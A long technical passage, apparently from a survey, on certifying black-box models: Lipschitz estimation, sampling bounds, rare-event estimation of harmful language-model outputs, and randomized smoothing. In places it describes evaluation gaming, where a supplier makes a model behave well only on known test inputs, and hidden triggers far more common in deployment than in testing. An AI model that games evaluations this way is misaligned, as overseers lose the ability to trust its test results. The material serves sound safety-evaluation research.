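With a finite sample, the threshold can even exclude an observed slope. If one slope out of a million is 100 and the rest are below 3, a Gaussian kernel of width 0.1 gives an estimated density of about 0.000004 at 100. This is below a threshold of β = 0.001, so the estimate of L stays near 3, even though the observed slope means L is at least 100.

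Control engineers have good reason to want a smoothness constant. In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) study machines that learn by trial and must never enter an unsafe state. Once such a machine has explored as much as its current knowledge allows, it can extend its safe zone only if data from inside the zone can be used to bound what happens outside it. Yang and colleagues prove that this requires some assumption of continuity.

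AdaLIPO, the version of LIPO for an unknown L, comes with a formula for how likely its estimate is to be valid. Malherbe and Vayatis start from a fixed list of candidate constants, such as the powers of 2, and use the smallest candidate that is at least as large as every observed slope. For a function with L = 3, the right candidate is 4, and the estimate reaches it as soon as some pair has a slope above 2. Let Γ be the probability that a random pair does. After t random queries, the estimate is valid with a probability of at least

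1 − (1 − Γ)^(t/2),

with t/2 rounded down. For Γ = 0.01, 598 queries are enough for 95%, and for Γ = 0.000001 it takes about six million.

The formula is correct for every Lipschitz function that is not constant, but Γ depends on the unknown function. For a tent 50 high and a millionth wide on an otherwise flat model, Γ is around 10⁻¹², and the formula reaches 95% only after trillions of queries. Comparing every pair of queries, as AdaLIPO does, would take fewer, but still millions. A user who has made 598 queries can't tell which of these cases applies.

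*A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (Keslin, 2026) gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant L for simulations whose outputs contain normally distributed noise. Noise makes even a lower bound harder to estimate, because two noisy outputs can differ by more than the underlying averages do. The method finds the smallest constant for which some Lipschitz function fits the averaged outputs reasonably well. With confidence 1 − α, the true L is at least this large, and the bound converges to L as the number of sampled inputs grows. Keslin states that nobody can estimate an upper bound on L without sampling every input.

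A large α doesn't guarantee an upper bound on L, though Keslin suggests that the result will then overestimate L more often and so can serve as an upper bound "in some sense". The confidence statement is that the result exceeds L with a probability of at most α, so raising α from 0.05 to 0.9 allows more overestimates but doesn't require any. Any overestimates come from noise in the answers, which is unrelated to how steep the function is between the sampled inputs.

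### Finding a maximum without knowing L

A poor estimate of L does less harm to someone who only wants to find a high output, because every query returns a real output whatever the estimate. At each step, AdaLIPO makes a purely random query with a fixed probability, and otherwise queries an input where the maximum could be, given its current estimate of L. Malherbe and Vayatis prove that the largest output it finds converges to the true maximum for every Lipschitz function. The random queries are needed because an algorithm can guarantee this convergence only if its queries eventually come arbitrarily close to every input.

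*Every Call is Precious* describes ECP, an algorithm that doesn't estimate L. It applies LIPO's rule for choosing among random candidates, but replaces L with a trial constant that starts very small, such as 0.01. It multiplies this constant by a fixed factor after each query and whenever it has rejected too many candidates in a row. The constant eventually exceeds L, and from then on the algorithm never excludes an input where the maximum could be.

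One comparison tested ECP and ten other algorithms on 30 problems with 2 to 1,000 variables, giving each algorithm 50 queries. ECP found the highest average value over 100 runs, or tied for it, on 13 problems, while the next best algorithm did so on 10. This is good evidence that ECP finds high outputs with few queries, but the comparison did not involve upper bounds.

The paper also proves a limit on how far the best output can fall below the maximum after n queries. With probability 1 − δ, the shortfall is at most

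D · L · (i* ln(1/δ)/n)^(1/d),

where D is the largest distance between two inputs and i* is the number of steps until the trial constant reaches L. Adding this limit to the best output would give a certificate, except that the formula contains L, both directly and through i*. Take one variable between 0 and 1, a growth factor of 1.1, 1,000 queries and δ = 0.05. The limit is then about 0.34 if L = 2, and more than 70 million if L = 100 million.

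Using the trial constant in place of L doesn't help, because nobody can tell when it has exceeded L and become valid, and it grows far too fast. With a growth factor of 1.1, it is above 10³⁹ after 1,000 queries.

### DeepGO and DeepAgn

Two programs from overlapping research groups apply Lipschitz optimisation to neural networks and report the results as verification. DeepGO, introduced in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2018), computes the range of a network's output over a box of inputs. With one variable, it uses the Piyavskii–Shubert rule of querying where the envelope is highest. With several variables, it nests such searches. For two variables, an inner search finds the highest output over x₂ for a fixed x₁, and an outer search looks for the x₁ that makes this output largest. If every search took ten steps, two variables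 would need 100 queries and eight variables 100 million.

The running time depends on the number of variables and on how long one query takes, so a network can be large if few of its inputs vary. Ruan and colleagues compared DeepGO with two programs that analyse the weights, SHERLOCK and Reluplex, on six networks with two inputs and an accuracy of ε = 0.01:

| Hidden layers | Neurons | DeepGO | SHERLOCK | Reluplex |
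|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.4 s | 1.9 s | 1 min 55 s |
| 1 | 200 | 1.0 s | 2.4 s | 13 min 58 s |
| 1 | 500 | 6.8 s | 17.8 s | timed out |
| 1 | 500 | 5.3 s | 7.6 s | timed out |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.8 s | 7 min 58 s | timed out |
| 6 | 250 | 15.1 s | 9 min 48 s | timed out |

DeepGO ran on a laptop, and the other times come from an earlier paper, which used a more powerful workstation. Ruan and colleagues also tested seven digit classifiers of 5 to 19 layers on 14-by-14-pixel images. They varied eight pixels at a time and kept the other 188 fixed. In one case, the confidence that an image showed a zero stayed between 74.36% and 99.98%, so no change to those eight pixels could alter the answer if the Lipschitz constant was valid.

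The paper describes two ways to get that constant. The first derives it from the weights, layer by layer, and gives a true upper bound. For sigmoid layers, this bound is twice the exact value of 1/4. The second is a "practical approach" that updates the constant during the search, setting it to η times the steepest slope between neighbouring queries, with η > 1. If the reported ranges were computed the second way, they are estimates. A later paper by some of the same researchers suggests they were, because it lists DeepGO among the tools that need only a network's confidence values.

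That later paper, *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2023), introduces DeepAgn, an explicitly black-box method. It uses the same nested search and the same rule of η times the steepest slope. Zhang and colleagues prove that recurrent networks, which process sequences, also have a finite Lipschitz constant L when their inputs are bounded, but DeepAgn doesn't calculate L.

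Both papers justify the rule with a limit. As the number of queries goes to infinity, the steepest observed slope approaches the true L, so η times that slope eventually exceeds L. The limit does not guarantee that this estimate exceeds L when the program stops and the user reads off the bound.

A guarantee in the limit is easy to get. After n evenly spaced queries, a certifier could assume that L is at most ln n, regardless of the outputs. For any Lipschitz model, this assumption holds for all large enough n, and the certified bounds converge to the true maximum. But if L is 100, the assumption is false until n reaches about 10⁴³.

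For DeepGO and DeepAgn, even the limit can fail. In an example with one variable and η = 2, let f(0) = 0.3 and f(1) = 0.5. The slope is 0.2, so the program sets L = 0.4 and queries the envelope's peak at x = 0.75. If the model returns 0.45, the steepest slope is still 0.2. The next two queries are at 0.5625 and 0.9375, and the model returns 0.4125 and 0.4875, so all five answers lie on a straight line. The envelope's highest point is now 0.506. With an accuracy of ε = 0.01, the program stops and reports that the output never exceeds 0.506.

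Between x = 0 and x = 0.5625, the envelope peaks at 0.469, which is below the 0.5 already found, so the program would never query that stretch again. If the model rises to 0.9 at x = 0.3 and comes back down, the reported bound remains false. The limit argument in the DeepGO paper assumes that the queries eventually fill the whole interval, because each step adds one. Here, infinitely many queries would fall between 0.75 and 1. AdaLIPO avoids this problem by also making random queries.

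Zhang and colleagues computed a classifier's safe radius, the largest change to the input that leaves its answer the same, with the constant L fixed at different values. With L = 0.1, the program returned a wrong radius. With L = 1 or more, it returned the correct one, and larger values only made it slower. They could tell that 0.1 was too small because they had results for larger constants to compare it with. The running time also grew exponentially with the number of pixels they varied.

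One experiment compared DeepAgn with POPQORN, which derives guaranteed bounds for recurrent networks from their weights. For a network that reads digit images in seven steps, POPQORN certified an average radius of 0.02, DeepAgn estimated 0.52, and an attack changed the answer at 0.84. The true average radius must therefore lie between 0.02 and 0.84. DeepAgn's figure is plausible and may be far more informative than POPQORN's, but the comparison can't confirm that it is correct.

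In another test, DeepAgn analysed a classifier of one-second sound recordings with 8,000 values each. It varied seven of the values and reported a safe radius of 0.1591. It also found several changes to six pixels that make a text-reading network misread a name. Anyone can confirm those examples by running the network, but the safe radius is only as reliable as the smoothness constant used to compute it.

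### Testing whether a function is Lipschitz

Instead of estimating L, a user could propose a value and test it. Computer scientists have studied this problem for functions on a finite grid. The test has to distinguish functions that satisfy the proposed constant from those that are ε-far from satisfying it, meaning that one would have to change the function's output on at least a fraction ε of the grid points to make it satisfy the constant.

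Testing a proposed Lipschitz constant takes relatively few queries. *Optimal bounds for monotonicity and Lipschitz testing over hypercubes and hypergrids* (2012) gives a test that takes on the order of (d log k)/ε queries for d variables with k values each. For 784 pixels with 256 brightness levels and ε = 0.01, that is about 630,000 queries, ignoring the constant factor. The test rejects only when it finds a pair of inputs with a slope steeper than the proposed constant allows, so a rejection is conclusive.

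Acceptance establishes much less. If the test accepts, the model probably agrees, on at least 99% of the grid, with some function that satisfies the constant everywhere. Its outputs on the rest of the grid could be any size. The test may well accept a model that satisfies the constant except for a spike on one input in a thousand, because the spike affects only 0.1% of the grid.

*Testing Lipschitz Property over Product Distribution* (2012) weights inputs by their probability when measuring how far a function is from satisfying a Lipschitz constant, assuming that each variable is drawn independently. The test samples pairs of binary inputs that differ in a single variable. The central result is a lower bound on the probability that such a pair violates the constant when the function is far from satisfying it. Weighting by probability makes the test more relevant to a model in use, as long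 as the assumed distribution matches the real one.

An ordinary test may reject a model that exceeds the Lipschitz constant on only a few inputs. A tolerant test must accept every function within ε of satisfying the constant and reject those that are clearly further away. *Local Lipschitz Filters for Bounded-Range Functions with Applications to Arbitrary Real-Valued Functions* (2023) gives a tolerant test for inputs of d bits, with a rejection threshold of 2.01ε. The number of queries grows like d raised to a power of about √(d log(d/ε)). For d = 784 and ε = 0.01, if we take the unstated constant in the exponent to be 1, the test needs more queries than the 2⁷⁸⁴ it would take to check every possible input. It needs fewer only for larger d.

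The same paper constructs filters, which query the original function and return the value of a nearby function that satisfies the chosen constant. A supplier could deploy the filtered model instead of the original. Users would then know a valid L without estimating it, but their certificates would apply only to the filtered model.

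## Guarantees from random sampling

Random queries can prove something about any model, with no smoothness constant, if the user accepts a statement about most inputs instead of all. Draw n inputs independently from a distribution D, query each one, and let M be the largest output. With confidence 1 − δ, the inputs whose output exceeds M have a total probability of at most p under D, provided that

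n ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − p)).

We can see why by ranking the inputs by output and considering the top group, whose total probability is p. If any draw lands in this group, M is at least the group's lowest output, so the inputs whose outputs exceed M have total probability at most p. The statement can fail only if all n draws miss the group, which happens with probability (1 − p)^n. The formula makes this probability at most δ.

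At 95% confidence, this takes 299 draws for p = 1% and about 3 million for p = one in a million. Raising the confidence to 99.9% multiplies the number of draws by only 2.3. The number of draws doesn't depend on how jagged the model is or how many input variables it has, so 299 draws are enough for p = 1% whether the model has one input variable or 784.

As in the earlier example with 300 random inputs, more draws make the exceptions rarer, but the bound doesn't limit their size.

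The 1% is also measured under D. If every group of inputs is at most c times as common in deployment as under D, the exceptions make up at most cp of deployment inputs. For c = 20, the 1% becomes 20%. In the earlier example, hidden triggers were 5,000 times as common in deployment as in testing, so the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. The model must also be fixed before the test inputs are drawn, because a supplier who knows them can make the model behave well on only those inputs.

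A heavily used model will probably exceed M at some point even if the distribution never changes. Suppose that no two outputs are equal and that the model receives N inputs from D after the n tests. Each of the n + N inputs is equally likely to have the highest output, so the probability that at least one of the N later outputs exceeds M is N/(n + N). After 3 million tests and a billion uses, this probability is 99.7%.

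Language models usually choose their words at random, so one prompt can produce many different responses. The same bound therefore applies to a single prompt, with responses in place of inputs. At 95% confidence, five acceptable responses rule out only a failure probability above 45%, while 150 rule out one above 2%. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, compared runs of five and 150 responses per prompt on 5,694 prompts, using Qwen 2.5 7B. Of the 4,923 prompts that produced no unsafe response in five tries, 790 produced at least one in the separate run of 150. The overall share of unsafe responses was almost the same in both runs, 7.50% and 7.54%, so a stable average doesn't show that prompts with no unsafe responses in a short run are safe.

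### Adding a Lipschitz constant

A known L limits how far outputs at the exceptions can exceed M. Suppose each input consists of d numbers between 0 and 1, the draws are uniform, and L = 1 in the maximum norm. Let x* be an input with the highest output. Every input within distance r of x* has an output at most r lower, so if any draw lands there, the maximum is at most M + r. In the worst case x* is a corner of the cube, and the part of the cube within distance r of it has volume r^d. The bound M + r therefore fails with probability at most (1 − r^d)^n, and the formula above with p = r^d gives the number of draws needed.

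With r = 0.1 and 95% confidence, random sampling needs 29 draws for one variable and 299 for two, while a grid needs 5 and 25 points. For ten variables, random sampling needs about 3 × 10¹⁰ draws, while a grid needs 9.8 million points for the same bound. At a million queries a second, the random draws take more than eight hours and the grid takes ten seconds, and the grid's bound is certain.

Most of this roughly 3,000-fold difference arises because x* could lie in a corner. If the user knew that x* was at least 0.1 from every edge, the neighbourhood would be 1,024 times as large and about 29 million draws would be enough. The remaining factor of three comes from requiring 95% confidence.

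The 95% guarantee applies to the sampling procedure, for a model fixed before the draws are made. After the draws, about 51 of the cube's 1,024 corners can be expected to have no draw within 0.1, and a model with a bump in one of those corners could violate the bound while staying within L. The envelope, computed from the same draws, would account for such bumps and give a looser bound with no failure probability.

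Random draws make sense mainly when the user can't choose the inputs, for example because the only data are records of past use. In that case r^d has to be replaced with the smallest probability that D gives to any neighbourhood of radius r. For real records, this probability can easily be close to zero.

### Probabilities too small to sample

If a single bad output would be a disaster, a tester may want to estimate its probability p even when p is as small as one in a billion. Ordinary sampling is impractical at this level because the number of draws needed for a given relative error grows like 1/p, as Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*. For p = 10⁻⁹, a standard error of 10% of p takes about 10¹¹ draws.

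Importance sampling draws from a different distribution, called the proposal, in which the event is common. To correct for the change, it weights each draw that shows the event by the draw's original probability divided by its probability under the proposal. Suppose an event has a probability of one in a million and the proposal produces it half the time, with every weight equal to 0.000002. Among 1,000 draws, about 500 show the event, and the estimate is 500 × 0.000002/1,000, which is one in a million.

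This works only if the proposal covers all the ways in which the event can happen. Suppose there are two, A and B, and B accounts for 90% of the event's probability. The proposal produces A half the time but B only once in a million draws. In 99.9% of tests with 1,000 draws, B never appears and the estimate is about 10⁻⁷, which is ten times too low. In the other 0.1%, a single B with a weight of 0.9 raises the estimate to about 0.0009, which is 900 times too high. The method is unbiased because the estimates average to the true probability over all tests, but any single estimate is far off. Checking the weights would rarely reveal the problem, because they are all the same in nearly every test.

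Bai and colleagues avoid the problem for ReLU networks with Gaussian inputs. They use the weights to search for the most probable input that triggers the event, exclude the half-space around it, and repeat until no part of the event is left. Sampling from a proposal distribution centred on these points provably keeps the number of draws from growing exponentially as the threshold rises. White-box access also makes it possible to prove bounds on the probability itself. *PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) does this for a classifier whose input contains random noise of a known distribution, by enclosing the network's output between two linear functions.

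### Rare outputs of small transformers

For language models, this line of work starts with *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024). Wu and Hilton used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight simple distributions of random prompts, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or Spanish words. The models always output the highest-scoring token, so only the prompts were random. For each model and distribution, the methods had to estimate how often each of 256 rare tokens would be the output. Wu and Hilton used 4.3 billion runs to measure the true values, which were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method was allowed 65,536 runs, in which ordinary sampling would produce fewer than one hit per token on average.

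Two of the methods were forms of importance sampling, which used the model's gradients to find prompts that favour the target token. The first changed the token probabilities at each position separately, and the second took a random walk through whole prompts, replacing one token at a time. The third method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), split the model's final internal activations into two components and recombined components from different prompts as if they were independent, which turned 65,536 activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The fourth fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

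Both forms of importance sampling beat QLD, and the bell-curve method was barely better than guessing the same constant for every token. None of the four methods works for someone who sees only the output token, because even the bell-curve method needs the scores behind it.

Wu and Hilton still think methods that don't search are promising. Suppose a model outputs the 256-bit SHA-256 hash of its input. Nobody can find an input with a given hash, so importance sampling estimates the probability of that hash as zero. Treating the hash as random immediately gives the sensible estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶.

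One proposal for getting from probabilities to worst cases is to use a distribution that gives every possible input some chance of appearing. An event with probability zero would then never happen. Certifying a model this way is very demanding. If all 20-token prompts are equally likely, each has a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁴, so ruling out even one bad prompt requires proving that the event's probability is smaller than that.

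Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, ran a new method on the same models and tokens in July 2026. It is a form of multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones:

1. Record the model's final activations on ordinary prompts and fit a heavy-tailed distribution to them.
2. Draw artificial activations from this distribution. Score each by how close the target token comes to winning.
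3. Set a level that some of them reach, and discard the rest. Replace those with copies of the survivors, and move the copies around at random without letting them drop below the level.
4. Repeat with higher levels until the target token wins, then multiply the shares that survived each round.

If a tenth survives each of six rounds, the estimate is one in a million.

Importance sampling often found no suitable prompt for the rarest tokens and returned zero. QLD's estimates were usually too high, especially for the rarest tokens. Splitting was the closest to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from token to token. Some of its estimates were far too low because the fitted distribution had the wrong tails.

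The best method therefore depends on how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it. Wu and Hilton's measure of error penalises an estimate ten times too low nearly five times as much as one ten times too high. It is also undefined for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a real tester wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu's scoring rule stays finite at zero and has a parameter α that sets the balance between the two errors. At α = 1.5 they count about equally, and splitting did best for the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD for the two-layer model. At α = 2, which is close to the older measure, QLD did best because it tends to overestimate.

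Even the values taken as true are imprecise at the lowest probabilities. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ turns up about four times in 4.3 billion runs, which gives a standard error of 48%. Parulekar and Liu say their estimates are not certified bounds. One reason is that an artificial activation may not correspond to any prompt a user could type.

### Harmful responses to a fixed prompt

Other researchers hold the prompt fixed and estimate how often random sampling leads the model to give a harmful response. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) started with 313 harmful requests and models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B always output the most likely next token, it gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random responses per request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74% of them.

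One importance sampling method draws responses from an unsafe version of a model, then weights them to estimate how often the original model responds harmfully. It adds a vector to the model's internal activations to make refusals less likely, blends the resulting word choices with those of the original, and in some settings switches to the original after the first few tokens. The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses and could estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 responses. It requires access to the model's weights and a second model to classify responses as harmful.

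The evidence is weakest for the rarest failures. Each request's reference value came from 10,000 ordinary responses, and the comparison excluded requests for which none of these was harmful. A request with a true probability of 10⁻⁴ would be excluded 37% of the time, and when included, its reference value would be too high by a factor of about 1.6 on average. The comparison had no suitable reference values for checking estimates far below 10⁻⁴.

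An accurate estimate for one prompt is also weak evidence about similar prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make harmful responses more likely. Rewording one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes raised the estimated probability of a harmful response from the model Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (September 2026), Yang, Mittal and colleagues estimated the probabilities of much rarer events. They train the proposal by changing the model's weights, guided by a substitute signal that rises as the model gets closer to the event, so they don't need examples of the event to start with. A penalty keeps the proposal from concentrating on a few easy ways of producing the event. They checked the method on more than 300 events with independently estimated probabilities,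 some as low as 10⁻⁹, using models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. In the setting that was easiest to verify, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events rarer than 10⁻⁷, with the compute for training included.

With 128 responses per estimate from the smaller model, 95% of estimates for these rarest events were within a factor of about 16 of the true value. Ordinary sampling would need billions of responses to measure events this rare. But Yang and colleagues warn that the weights they observe "cannot certify coverage of unobserved event paths", which is the problem with B in the example above. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses a random walk through complete responses that favours those with a high score. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, this method never found an event with a verified probability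 below about 10⁻⁵.

### From a small test to deployment

A developer may instead want to predict how a model will respond to the worst of the millions of prompts it will receive after release. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) do this by extrapolation in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each test prompt, they measure the elicitation probability Q, the chance that the model responds with a given bad behaviour. They then assume that −ln Q for the worst of n prompts falls as a power of n.

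Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a two-in-a-billion chance Q of producing a bad output (−ln Q = 20), and the worst of 1,000 has a 0.005% chance (−ln Q = 10). If each further tenfold increase in prompts also halves −ln Q, the worst of 10,000 prompts will have a 0.7% chance (−ln Q = 5) and the worst of 100,000 an 8% chance (−ln Q = 2.5). Testers can therefore forecast failures in a larger set of prompts even if they saw none in the test.

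Each prompt's score is −ln(−ln Q). The method fits a straight line to the ten highest scores, relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher. This fit is justified by extreme value theory, which the CLEVER score also uses to estimate L.

They tested the method with prompts asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. For most tests they calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which requires access to the model's token probabilities. But the method also works with repeated queries, and with at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 prompts, it correctly predicted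 75% of the time whether the worst prompt's probability would exceed 50%.

Any prediction beyond the test data assumes that the line continues. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 is of a special kind that always causes a failure. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of containing none of them, in which case the line describes only ordinary prompts. A million prompts in deployment would include about ten of the special kind. This is the same problem as in the spike argument, and choosing a different curve does not avoid it.

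*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) separates the forecast's error into parts. One is noise from the small number of scores, which tends to make the forecast too high and probably helps explain why Jones and colleagues saw fewer underestimates than overestimates. Another arises when the tail curves away from the line, as it does if the scores follow a bell curve or have an upper limit, and it can make the forecast too high or too low. A third arises when deployment contains a kind of prompt that the test lacks, and it always makes the forecast too low.

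Schwarzer and Niekum used real user prompts marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability, across further prompts, that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, a forecast from 250 test prompts for 2,050 further prompts was too low by a factor of about 60. Both sets were split at random from the same collection, so a change in how people use the model did not cause the error.

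The proposed remedy is to retrain the model so that its tail fits the line. In a game where the model has to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much rarer. Retraining requires access to the weights, however, and a better forecast doesn't by itself mean a safer model. Without a safeguard against raising the risk, retraining cut the squared error from 2.9 to 0.33 but raised the highest probability of a leak from about 11% to more than 50%.

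## Adding noise to make a model smooth

A user who can't find out how smooth a model is can change the model instead. Randomised smoothing replaces f, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1, with

F(x) = the average of f(x + z),

where z adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of x. F has a known modulus of continuity whatever f is. Anyone with black-box access can approximate F by querying f at noisy copies of x and averaging the answers. A narrow spike in f hardly matters, because the average dilutes it.

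### Why the average is smooth

Let Φ(a) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below a, and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of this function, so that Φ(−2.33) is about 0.01 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. If x and x′ are a Euclidean distance t apart, then

Φ⁻¹(F(x′)) ≤ Φ⁻¹(F(x)) + t/σ.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the corresponding result for classifiers. Two papers from the same year, *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) and *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019), extended it to any function with outputs between 0 and 1. The proof looks for the worst possible f:

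1. Suppose F(x) = p. Among all functions that average p over the noise around x, find the one with the highest average over the noise around x′.
2. Raising f at a point y raises both averages, each in proportion to how likely the noise is to reach y. The best points to raise are those that the noise around x′ reaches much more often than the noise around x.
3. For Gaussian noise, this ratio grows steadily in the direction from x to x′. The worst f is therefore 1 on the far side of a flat boundary perpendicular to that direction, and 0 on the near side.
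4. For this f, F(x′) is exactly Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + t/σ), so no other f can give a higher value.

F also has an ordinary Lipschitz constant of about 0.4/σ, but the curved bound is much tighter when F(x) is close to 0 or 1.

### What 688 noisy queries certify

Suppose f outputs only 0 or 1, and it returns 0 on all 688 noisy copies of x. By the earlier formula for random samples, F(x) is then at most 0.01 with 99.9% confidence. If σ = 0.5, F is at most Φ(−2.33 + 1), or about 0.092, at every input within distance 0.5 (one standard deviation) of x. The Lipschitz constant alone would give a weaker bound of 0.41.

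As before, the number of random queries doesn't depend on the number of input variables, yet here the result holds for a whole neighbourhood.

However, the certificate applies only to F. The original model f could still return 1 at x, because the noise has zero probability of landing exactly there, so the certificate gives users no guarantee if the supplier keeps serving f. Serving F requires many noisy queries for every input, and even then users receive only an estimate of F. The certificate also covers only inputs near x. Since F is smooth, such neighbourhoods could in principle cover all of X, but this would take exponentially many queries, as described earlier. Each certificate also has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so we should expect up to ten false certificates among 10,000 certified inputs.

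### Certified accuracy and its price

For a classifier, the smoothed model returns the class that f picks most often under noise. If that class has a probability of at least p > 1/2, the answer can't change within a Euclidean distance of σΦ⁻¹(p). Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy queries to guess the winning class and 100,000 more to find a p that is valid with 99.9% confidence. On ImageNet photographs this took 110 seconds per image. The certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the smoothed model classifies correctly with at least that certified radius:

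| Radius | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% | 1.00 |

A change of length 1.0 could turn one pixel value from 0 to 255, or alter 1,000 of them by 8.

The certified radius grows slowly with the number of queries. If every noisy copy gets the same answer, 688 queries certify a radius of 2.3σ and 100,000 certify 3.8σ, but 5σ takes about 24 million. Large radii therefore need a large σ, which lowers ordinary accuracy because the noise obscures the image.

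Prediction without a certificate takes less computation. With 100 queries per image, the smoothed classifier took 0.15 seconds and was right 65% of the time for σ = 0.25. It returns no answer when the vote is too close, which happened for 12% of images with 100 queries and 1% with 10,000.

Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. A user who can't retrain the model can put a denoiser in front of it. The guarantee still holds because the denoiser and model together are another f. The best denoisers are diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, found that the cleaned images differ more from the originals as σ grows. They retrained the classifier on the noise that misled it most, which improved certified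 accuracy on three image benchmarks but requires access to its weights. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) changes the denoising instead, which improved accuracy on ImageNet by two percentage points at radius 0 but by less at larger radii.

The best σ also differs from image to image, but choosing σ separately for each input would break the proof, because a neighbouring input might get a different σ and hence a different F. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) solves this with a second smoothed model that chooses σ and certifies that its choice stays the same for nearby inputs. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and the total failure probability is the sum of the two. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, certified accuracy rose by 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% at radii 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0, relative to earlier methods that vary σ. On ImageNet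 the gains were 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. Prediction takes about 60% more computation than standard smoothing.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports much higher certified accuracies on CIFAR-10, with 86.1% at radius 0.5 and 81.0% at radius 3.0. It measures distance as the sum of the changes to all pixel values. Earlier smoothing with uniform noise had reached 69.8% and 29.2% at those radii. The new method replaces the network near each input with a linear approximation and calculates the effect of the noise on that, instead of estimating the average from queries alone.

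I would not treat those figures as black-box certificates. With uniform noise between −λ and λ, the winning probability alone can never certify a radius above λ. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, certifying a radius of 3.0 this way requires a λ of at least 3, so the noise can shift a pixel by three times the full brightness range in either direction. It is hard to believe that 81% of images remain recognisable under that much noise. Most of the gain probably comes from the linear approximation, in which case the certificates are only as reliable as that approximation.

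Attacks give a rough check on how tight the certificates are. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) used 200 noisy queries per certificate and compared certified accuracy with the share of inputs that withstood an attack. The share that withstood attack was higher in every test, by up to 30 percentage points. The paper attributes the gap to the small number of queries, but a stronger attack might have narrowed it. The share also leaves out inputs that the model misclassified before any attack, which certified accuracy normally counts as failures.

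### The worst function that fits the answers

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing*, generalize the search for the worst f. They take a class of functions known to contain the model (here, every function with outputs between 0 and 1), keep those whose average around x matches the observed one, and find the lowest average that any of them could have around a nearby x′. The envelope for a known L applies the same idea to Lipschitz functions.

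Searching through all these functions sounds hopeless, but it reduces to a search over one number, λ. Write π₀ for the density of the noise around x and π₁ for its density around x′. If the average around x is p, the average around x′ is at least

λp − ∫ max(0, λπ₀(z) − π₁(z)) dz

for every λ ≥ 0, and the best λ gives the certificate. For Gaussian noise, the result is the bound of Cohen and colleagues. For Laplace noise of scale b, with distance measured as the sum of all changes, it certifies a radius of −b ln(2(1 − p)), which is 3.9b for p = 0.99.

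The formula implies a trade-off, since concentrating the noise near x keeps p high but spreading it widely makes the two densities harder to tell apart. Zhang and colleagues argue that Gaussian noise handles this trade-off badly in high dimensions, because nearly all of it lies in a thin shell far from x. With 784 pixels and σ = 0.5, the noisy copies are almost always at a distance of 13 to 15 from x, even when the certificate covers inputs within 0.5 of x.

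They therefore designed noise that falls closer to the centre, and report better certified accuracy. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) tested noise of the same general form and found that it did only as well as Gaussian noise for Euclidean distance. The choice of noise matters more for other distances. When distance was measured as the sum of all changes, uniform noise did significantly better than Gaussian or Laplace noise.

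### Medians for real-valued outputs

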